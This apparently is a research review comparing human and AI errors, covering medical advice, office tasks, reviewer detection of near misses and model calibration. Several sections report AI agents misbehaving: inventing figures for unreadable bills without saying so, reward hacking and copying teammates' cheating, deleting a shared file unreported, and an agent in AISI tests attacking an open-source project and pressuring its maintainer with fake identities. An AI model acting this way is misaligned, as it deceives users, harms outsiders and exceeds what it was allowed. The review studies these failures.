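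### How often people repeat their own errors

Hägele and colleagues compared models with people through a survey of impressions. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, well-known humans, other living things and organisations. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single set of goals. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey did not measure whether anyone repeats their errors.

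Some of the best data on whether people repeat their errors come from fingerprint examiners. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the pairs before. The retest included 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly decided that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. The examiners repeated 68 of these errors, or 30%. They made this kind of error on only 3% of the matching pairs they had not got wrong the first time.

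For results that are either right or wrong, error-incoherence is the probability that an error does not recur, so the examiners' figure is about 0.70. This is generous to them, because it counts any decision except the original error as a success. They correctly matched the prints in only 47 of the 226 cases, and most of the other changed decisions were "inconclusive". The retest included only four cases of the opposite error, matching prints from different fingers, which was too few to analyse. The examiners repeated none of them.

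Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner would have made the same error 19% of the time. Much of the repetition therefore seems to come from misleading prints rather than individual examiners' habits. People also tended to repeat their errors in Studdiford and Lupyan's test of everyday reasoning.

The figure of 0.70 can't be compared directly with the models' figures, because the tasks were different and the examiners could have changed in the seven months between tests. That gap may not have mattered much, though. When examiners judged whether a print was good enough to identify someone, they repeated 92% of their decisions after a few days and 90% after seven months. A direct comparison would give people and models the same questions several times and record which wrong answers they gave.

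## Severity of errors in professional work and by AI agents

Most professional work has no single right answer. Two doctors can write different plans for the same patient and both be right, so researchers usually ask experts to judge the work. The experts tend to rate how harmful an error is, which only sometimes shows how far the plan or report was from acceptable work.

### Medical advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) judged models and physicians on the same scale. They took 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and listed the actions a doctor might take in each, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians then rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9.

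A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, 7 and 3 mean mild harm, and 4 to 6 mean the action is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The scale therefore covers both omissions, where a plan lacks a needed action, and false additions, where it includes one it shouldn't. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

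The original study tested 31 models on 100 cases. The best five made about 12 to 15 severe errors each, and the two worst made about 40 each. A doctor who offered every patient only reassurance would have made 29. Omissions accounted for half of all harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones. Much of their share of severe errors comes from the cases themselves, since omissions would account for 63.9% of severe errors even if a model picked actions at random.

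Omissions are hard to rank by how far they fall from the intended behaviour, but they are a familiar kind of failure because people often make them.

Ten internal medicine physicians also wrote plans for 30 of the cases, without AI tools. Wu and colleagues gave each plan a safety score, which falls with every harmful error, and most for severe ones. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The average model also included every important action in more cases than the physicians, so the physicians probably omitted more. But the safety score combines the number of errors with their severity, as distance per task does, so it can't show whether the physicians' errors were worse or only more frequent.

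In a 2026 revision with newer models and specialised clinical tools, the systems made a severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. That share was highest for the weakest systems, so false additions made up a larger share of the better systems' severe errors.

One of the paper's examples shows that a dangerous addition can be close to good advice. A patient with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Gemini's plan addressed the right problem with ordinary precautions, but it exposed the patient to a worse reaction.

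The share of omissions is probably somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues found that the language model that did the scoring often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. Otherwise the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The scoring was fairly easy, because the model only had to match each plan to ratings physicians had already made. Asking models to rate harm themselves is riskier. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which takes that approach, cites a study in which different model judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores.

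The revision also includes a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote six plans, two of them with access to GPT-5.4. Access improved their plans, although many physicians made little use of it. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own would have produced plans that scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's alone. The physicians and the model therefore left out different things, much as people and vision models fail on different photographs.

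### Hospital summaries

What a summary of a hospital stay should contain is clearer than what a treatment plan should contain, because a reader can check the summary against the patient's record. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a comparison at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, in which eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which one in each pair a physician had written.

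| | Language model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Median completeness (out of 5) | 4.5 | 5 |
| Median correctness (out of 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Median conciseness (out of 5) | 5 | 4.5 |
| Summaries that both reviewers trusted | 85.3% | 95.5% |

The model's summaries were typically as correct as the physicians' but left out more, which fits the pattern in medical advice. However, a median correctness score of 5 doesn't rule out a few badly wrong summaries, and the reviewers rejected nine of the model's summaries as untrustworthy.

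*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 100 emergency visits. The models' summaries included some invented information and omitted some that mattered. Individual errors had little potential for harm on average, but an average can hide more harmful errors. The study also did not compare the models' summaries with physician-written summaries of the same visits.

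### Office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a wider range of jobs, using tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, collected from professionals in 44 occupations. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The researchers then asked more experts how bad GPT-5's work was on the tasks where it had lost to the human expert.

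| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| The model's work was actually better | 23% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human's | about 48% |
| Bad: unfit for use, but not dangerous | about 26% |
| Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong | about 3% |

If we leave out the ratings that disagreed with the original verdict, about 38% of GPT-5's losing work was bad or catastrophic.

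These categories mix an error's distance from the intended behaviour with the harm it does. The examples of "bad" work are nonsense, irrelevance and incoherence, which are far errors, but the examples of "catastrophic" work include a wrong diagnosis, which could be a near miss. The two categories together probably overstate how many far errors GPT-5 made, because a report can be unfit for use without being irrelevant. GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting, while the other models most often lost because they did not fully follow the instructions.

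The larger gap in the evidence is that Patwardhan and colleagues rated the severity of failures only in the model's work. Experts preferred GPT-5's work on 39% of tasks, so there was also plenty of losing human work to rate. Without those ratings, we can't tell whether the model's 3% rate of catastrophic failures is higher or lower than the professionals' rate.

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 people, three for each of 16 tasks, and gave the same tasks to four agent systems. The human and agent workflows shared 83% of their steps, nearly always in the same order, but the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower.

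Some of the agents' errors were small, such as grouping entries by date without being asked. Others were stranger. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet but could not read the scans, so it made up plausible figures and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. Another had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied, so it looked for reports online instead.

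The invented figures are hard to place on any measure of distance. The agent produced the right kind of file with believable amounts, so the spreadsheet as a whole looks almost right, but the amounts have no connection to the bills. A person can also invent figures, but a person who can read a bill has less reason to. Wang and colleagues describe the agents' failures in detail, but they describe the people's work mostly where it went beyond the instructions, for example by making a web page that also worked on phones. They give no matching list of human errors.

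### How often agents cheat

The spreadsheet is an example of an agent making an unfinished task look finished. *Reward hacking* is a broader term for cheating in which an agent satisfies a check or a score without doing what the user wanted. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks.

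| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Evidently, not all capable models cheat frequently.

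A cheating rate measures how often agents depart from the task but not how far, so it counts a harmless shortcut the same as a damaging one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The user had asked it to delete files, so the action was close to the intended one, but the other team could have lost a lot of work.

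The rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of such exercises. NIST cautions that its detection tool may have missed some cases.

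AI agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated. When agents moved to a new problem and had no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had seen cheating succeed and 32% for those that had not. A model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a team, and many agents may make the same error at once.

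### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across a more serious case in July 2026 while measuring how well agents could solve cybersecurity exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off, so that the tests would measure their full capabilities.

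In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against outside targets on the live internet without authorisation. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them.

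This error was arguably far from the intended behaviour. AISI wanted a solution to an exercise, and the agent attacked people who had nothing to do with it. A human security tester who did this during a training exercise would astonish colleagues and might well face prosecution. According to the trade publication Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not anticipated conduct this extensive and severe, even though its job is to look for dangerous behaviour.

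One can also see the agent's behaviour as the competent pursuit of an objective that was close to the right one but wrong. AISI wanted the agent to solve the exercise without harming anyone outside it, but the agent acted as if the goal were to solve the exercise by any available means. These objectives differ by one condition, or about one line on an edit scale like the one LeGris and colleagues used for grid puzzles. Each step the agent took made sense given its objective, so in Reason's terms this was a planning mistake rather than a slip.

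The circumstances lend some support to the idea of a nearby objective. A configuration error left the exercises with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards less conventional methods. The testers also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because they assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told. Explicit rules do help. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. In an earlier study, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, possibly because they had misunderstood what the rules allowed.

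However, misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the attack on the software project. At first, AISI could not tell whether the agent had taken the situation for fiction, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately.

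Both descriptions can be right, because the agent's objective was close to the intended one but the outcome it worked towards was far from it. The man who went upstairs to dress for dinner and got into bed made the same kind of error, but he would have done no more damage if he had been cleverer. An agent with a slightly wrong objective can move further from what the user wanted as it becomes more capable, because it can carry out plans that a weaker agent would have to abandon.

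Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models behave this way more often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, although those scenarios are much more mundane. In the October replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. Their output also included statements that they were being tested more often, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

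### Selected incidents and missing human rates

The attack became well known because it was so unusual. In 112 of the 122 runs, AISI found no unauthorised action of this kind. Anthropic reviewed four other incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. A wider scan, which did not cover the AISI incident, found no further cases as severe.

Collections of incidents are useful for learning what agents can do, but they also can't show how agents' typical errors compare with their worst ones. For example, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests but leaves out some of the cheating attempts found in those tests.

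Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is less selective and covers 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. A language model rated 40.7% of them as having caused no real damage, 38.1% as recoverable losses, 17.1% as costly to put right and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. The last figure is close to the 3% of catastrophic failures in *GDPval*, but it is a share of complaints, whereas the *GDPval* figure is a share of losing work. People seldom post about errors they fixed in a minute, so severe errors probably make up a smaller share of all agent errors, although the complaints also leave out errors that users never noticed.

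Employees also delete files that colleagues need, invent figures when a deadline is close and do just enough to pass an inspection, but human rates for the same tasks are mostly missing. Gray Swan's table ranks only AI models. Researchers could measure a human baseline by hiring contractors to attempt the same 25 scenarios with the same instructions and opportunities to cheat. Some contractors would probably delete the other team's file, and the comparison would show whether they did so more or less often than the agents and whether they told anyone.

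## Which errors human reviewers catch

In most experiments, people catch far errors more often than near misses. Reviewers may not think to look for a far error, but it can stand out. A tired nurse might overlook 5 milligrams of morphine where the doctor meant 0.5, but would notice a recipe in place of the prescription. The difference depends on the reviewer having some idea of what the right answer should look like, and it can disappear when a far error is well presented.

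### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this *Moses illusion* in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be faulty, then included four faulty ones. Participants answered these as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, although they knew the relevant facts. The rate fell to 26.5% in a second study, in which participants judged statements as true or false and the wrong name came at the start.

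A third study varied the name substituted for Noah. More people missed the error when the substitute was closer in meaning to Noah, and the illusion disappeared when it was "Nixon". Later researchers found that similar-sounding names also strengthen the illusion and that expertise weakens it.

The leading explanation is *partial matching*, in which people compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of those parts fit. Moses is a major Old Testament figure, so he fits well enough.

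Trying harder helps people notice errors only a little. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a "can't say" option. On the 20 questions that were faulty, students answered as if the question were sound 9.7 times on average and chose "can't say" 7.9 times. Some of those 9.7 errors came from not knowing the facts, since a separate group of students knew only 69.7% of the facts behind the questions. In further experiments, paying for correct answers reduced the errors only slightly.

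### Near misses in legal classification

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on reporting illegal posts, a task closer to a professional's review of AI output than a trivia question with a swapped name. European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and some platforms make the user choose which law a post breaks. The researchers built an imitation social network and recruited 450 people in Germany. Each person saw twelve posts, ten harmless and two illegal, and had to pick the right provision of German law for the illegal ones.

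A third of the participants worked without AI. The other 300 had an AI assistant that was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other, so each of them saw one AI error. Half of them saw a single recommended provision with a short reason. The other half saw arguments for and against each candidate provision, and the strongest supporting arguments were for the wrong one.

The researchers chose at random whether the wrong suggestion was a near miss, too broad or irrelevant. The table shows how often people still picked the right provision. The percentages for each type of error are rough calculations from the study's odds ratios and group sizes, and don't account for small differences between the legal cases.

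| AI suggestion | Example for a post that incites hatred | Right with a single recommendation | Right with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Incitement to crime | about 23% | about 76% |
| Too broad | Defamation of religions | about 44% | about 78% |
| Irrelevant | Forgery of data | about 75% | about 70% |
| All wrong suggestions | | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct suggestion | | 86.7% | 82.0% |

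Near misses harmed decisions the most. When people saw a single recommendation, their odds of deciding correctly were 10.3 times higher if it was irrelevant than if it was a near miss. The odds (right decisions for each wrong one) were about 3 compared with 0.3, so people were right roughly three times as often, not ten times. The true ratio of the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 28.

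In Sekwenz and colleagues' statistical model, this difference depends on the type of assistance, although they describe it as independent. The model includes a separate term for how the two types of assistance differ on irrelevant errors. With that term included, people who saw arguments for and against did about equally well whatever the error. The arguments helped most with near misses, where they raised the odds of a right decision roughly elevenfold. They had no detectable effect on irrelevant suggestions, which most people already rejected.

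The link between an error's distance from the intended behaviour and whether reviewers catch it therefore depends on how they check. People who see one recommendation ask whether it seems right, and a nearly correct one does, whereas people who have to weigh several options at least consider the right one. Weighing the options took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 when the AI was right.

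The participants were lay people using a made-up interface that offered a selected set of provisions, and the illegal posts came from only four kinds of case. Only 52 people in each AI-assisted group saw a near miss. Each person saw a single error, so the experiment also couldn't show whether reviewers learn a system's typical errors over time, as people who check the same tool every day presumably would.

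### Expert reviewers

*EduPanel* (2026) tested people with more relevant knowledge. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Size of the planted error | Errors the experts caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The experts also objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so some of their catches were probably luck. Distance here is measured in points on a rating scale rather than in meaning, but the pattern is the same as with the legal provisions. Far errors were not obvious even to experts, who missed 45% of the ratings that were 4 points off. They also seldom changed their own ratings after disagreeing with the AI's.

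AI reviewers show a similar pattern. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real astrophysics and machine learning papers, and most AI reviewers found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. This is weaker evidence about distance, because "subtle" already means hard to spot.

### Far errors that look right

People can notice that an answer is far from correct only if they know roughly what the correct answer is. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged language models' answers to problems about digital logic circuits. On the seven questions where no model's answer matched the official solution, 68% of the students' judgments labelled an incorrect answer as correct. Students often accepted answers that differed greatly from the official timing diagrams, apparently because the explanations were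 plausible. The 68% figure may be somewhat too high, because the students were judging which model was right, which could have encouraged them to pick one.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise found that fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. The agent that made up figures for bills it could not read is an example. Anyone who compared its spreadsheet with the bills would see at once that the figures were wrong, but a reader without the bills can judge only by whether the amounts look plausible.

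How easy an answer is to check can also matter more than how close it is to the correct one. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), people judged models' answers to sums, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy sums and a wide range of anagrams, but did so more often on the other questions. An anagram is hard to solve but easy to check. If a model unscrambles "ngiotuq" as "quotient", the answer is spelled much like the correct "quoting", but anyone who counts the letters can reject it.

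On harder questions, reviewers recognised the difficulty but still often accepted wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues also compared 32 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4. They divided answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where the last group included refusals and text that did not answer the question at all. They then calculated

share of failures that are wrong answers = incorrect / (incorrect + avoidant)

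This share rose as models grew larger and as developers trained them to follow instructions. Older models often failed by producing output that nobody could mistake for an answer, while newer ones gave plausible wrong answers. This changes what reviewers have to detect, but it doesn't measure how far the errors fall from the intended behaviour, since a plausible answer can be completely wrong. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2020 to 2023 and did not use long reasoning or outside tools. Its reviewers were also mostly non-experts.

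Current models often write out their reasoning, but a reviewer may find it easy to follow and still misunderstand how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered questions about which steps in such texts depended on which others, and got only 29% right on average. People with scientific training or more experience of AI did no better.

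### What strange errors do to trust

An error that a reviewer notices also affects how much they trust the next answer. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied this in *Human Learning about AI* with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. Asked which car seat brand to buy, it might explain where to install a car seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but the first is closer to the question.

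The researchers call the first answer more *reasonable*. In their theory, an answer's reasonableness is its similarity, as people see it, to the closest useful answer:

reasonableness of an answer = max over useful answers *a* of similarity(answer, *a*)

The researchers asked parents how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. This measure is the reverse of error distance, and it also works for questions with several good answers. The researchers then selected five pairs of failures from real conversations. Other parents had rated the two failures in each pair as equally useless but not equally reasonable.

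In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three useful answers from the chatbot, then two useless ones. For the useless answers, the first group saw the more reasonable answer from each pair and the second group saw the less reasonable one. Estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more in the second group, and trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of the second group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the first. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the second group (only about 6 people) and 3.3% of the first (about 15) had used the chatbot.

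Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this reaction is partly mistaken. An absurd answer from a person is a strong sign of incompetence, but Dewey was highly accurate overall and gave absurd answers because it measured similarity differently from people.

The strangeness of an error mattered less in another setting. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) showed people pictures in which an AI system had to mark everyone near a railway track. Missing somebody who was barely visible lowered the system's rating by about 30 points, and missing somebody who was easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more. Most of the drop came from the miss itself, perhaps because people judged the possible harm as well as the mistake.

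A visibly absurd error may help a reviewer by giving them a reason to check the next answer more carefully, while an unnoticed near miss gives no such warning. However, these studies measured ratings, trust and willingness to use a system, not whether people who trusted it less caught more errors.

### What people expect a model to find hard

Reviewers with limited time have to decide which answers to check. If they expect an AI model to struggle where people do, they will check the hard questions and may miss errors on the easy ones.

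Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect an AI model to do worse on questions that people find hard. They used 414 school mathematics questions, on which ChatGPT 3.5 scored 82% and people scored 67%. The model's results had no correlation with how hard people found the questions, but participants still expected one. Difficulty affected their predictions for the model about half as much as their predictions for another person. Seeing the model fail an easy question also lowered their expectations of it more than seeing it fail a hard one.

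The difficulty people have with different kinds of task can be a misleading guide to which kinds current models will do badly. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do worse on the kinds that people found easy.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They collected 18,972 examples in which a person estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. They trained a small language model to predict these revisions, and used its predictions to score how well eight larger models matched people's expectations:

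score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's estimate of the probability that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The scores were averaged and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An α of 1 represents a person who relies on a model only when at least 50% sure it is right, and an α of 99 represents one who needs to be 99% sure.

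Of the models tested, GPT-4 scored highest when α = 1 (0.569) but lowest when α = 99 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The second result rests on a small difference between models. With α = 99, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it roughly a 62% chance of being right on those questions. The best score, from the much weaker Alpaca, was 0.392, or about 61%. A difference of one percentage point, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, may well be due to chance. There is better evidence that people were too confident about the wrong answers of all eight models, which doesn't suggest that they would have known which answers to check.

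### If errors move closer to the target

If more capable models make errors closer to the target, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. The total number of missed errors could still go up or down:

missed errors = number of errors × share that the reviewer misses

Suppose reviewers overlook three-quarters of near misses and a quarter of far errors, roughly as people given a single recommendation did in the experiment on illegal posts. The table compares an older model with two hypothetical successors.

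| | Near misses in 100 tasks | Far errors in 100 tasks | Errors missed | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Successor A | 4 | 1 | 3.25 | 65% |
| Successor B | 7 | 0 | 5.25 | 75% |

Both successors make fewer errors than the older model, but the reviewer misses a larger share of them. Successor A still leaves fewer missed errors than the older model. Successor B leaves slightly more, because its errors are harder to see and the resulting rise in the share missed outweighs the drop in errors.

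There is fairly good evidence that people miss near errors more often. It comes from trivia questions, legal categories and expert ratings, though the effect seems to depend on how people check. The evidence that errors get closer to the intended behaviour as models improve is weaker. This is more likely than not for image classifiers, but language models show little sign of it once they understand the question. Researchers also planted the errors in the experiments on legal posts and teaching videos, so these don't show how often people would catch the errors that weaker and stronger models make by themselves. It is therefore reasonable to infer that people would miss a larger share of errors as models improve, but nobody has observed this directly.

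Developers could also train models so that their wrong answers look more reasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the people who rate a model's answers during training could consider how reasonable a wrong answer looks. An interview in MIT IDE's *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* includes a similar proposal, on the grounds that some mistakes damage trust more than others. Such training could stop users from abandoning a good system over one odd answer. But if it made wrong answers look more reasonable without making them rarer, users would trust the model more and probably catch fewer of its errors.

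## Oversight built for human errors

Most ways of checking work grew out of long experience with human mistakes. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) lists several. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get worse at a task they repeat for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on and count the instruments so that none are left inside the patient. Businesses use double-entry bookkeeping, and courts hear appeals.

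Schneier and Sanders argue that such safeguards work because people can guess where others will go wrong. Human errors tend to fall at the edge of a person's knowledge, and they tend to cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and is likely to say "I don't know" when asked about calculus. They say language models' errors follow neither pattern. A model might be as likely to output that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong, and both answers would sound equally confident.

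Two remedies have been suggested. One is to train models to make more humanlike mistakes, for example by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily than intelligible ones. The other is to build new safeguards for the errors that models do make. For example, people could ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which no human expert would tolerate, and combine the answers.

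Both remedies have problems. Asking again does little about errors that a model repeats, as Tan and colleagues found. An intelligible error is probably closer to the right answer, which makes it easier for a reviewer to miss.

### Where current models fail

In Kelly and colleagues' test, the errors of late-2026 models clustered, often in tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects in pictures. The claim that models' errors are spread evenly does not fit models of that period.

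The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes another possible cluster in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In this account, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles greatly to work out what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement.

Clustered errors are easier to oversee than random ones because people can learn where the clusters are. They have to learn this from the model's record, though, because if they rely on their experience of colleagues, they will look in the wrong places. A new model may also have different clusters.

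### Signs of doubt

Some models now signal when they are likely to be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. Some questions needed careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for one word from a well-known book, or for facts almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

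The researchers scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% will score 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, was worst at 0.367.

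The near-tie at the top somewhat overstates how well the models judge their own answers, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying their confidence from question to question improved Gemini's score by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103, so the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of that difference comes from the unknowable questions, where the better models typically stated 25% confidence but guessed right far more often. The comparison also includes only one volunteer, and the test did not include GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

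Many organisations escalate a case to someone more senior when the person handling it is unsure. This rule depends on errors coming with doubt, because it misses any made with confidence. It could work fairly well with Claude Opus 4.6, whose stated probabilities covered the whole range and were higher for answers that were more often right. It would work badly with Flash-Lite, which gave nearly every answer a probability either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions.

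The missing doubt may be largely a reporting problem. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state follows an almost unrelated direction in that activity. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised it for overconfident errors. Afterwards, it stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate. This way of making models' errors more humanlike has the fewest drawbacks, because it adds a warning to a wrong answer without making the answer look more plausible.

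### Exams made for people

A licensing exam covers a tiny part of what a doctor or an accountant needs to know. It works because people who can answer its questions can nearly always do related things it doesn't test. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains the assumption behind this reasoning.

Take the concept of a haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function *f* that gives 1 for any text it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 for any other. One interpretation, *c*, is correct. People hold only a limited set *H* of interpretations, because they misunderstand things in structured ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* that exposes every human misunderstanding:

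if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept, but a model may not, because its interpretation may lie outside *H*. Mancoridis and colleagues call correct answers without understanding *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were only façades. They conclude that an exam for people is a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Strictly, it is enough that models can't have any misunderstanding that a person couldn't have.

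To look for such cases, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed about 40% of the time when writing or editing an example. They were wrong about 27.5% of the time when judging whether an example fitted the concept, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. (The paper doubles the 27.5% and reports it as 0.55.) In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

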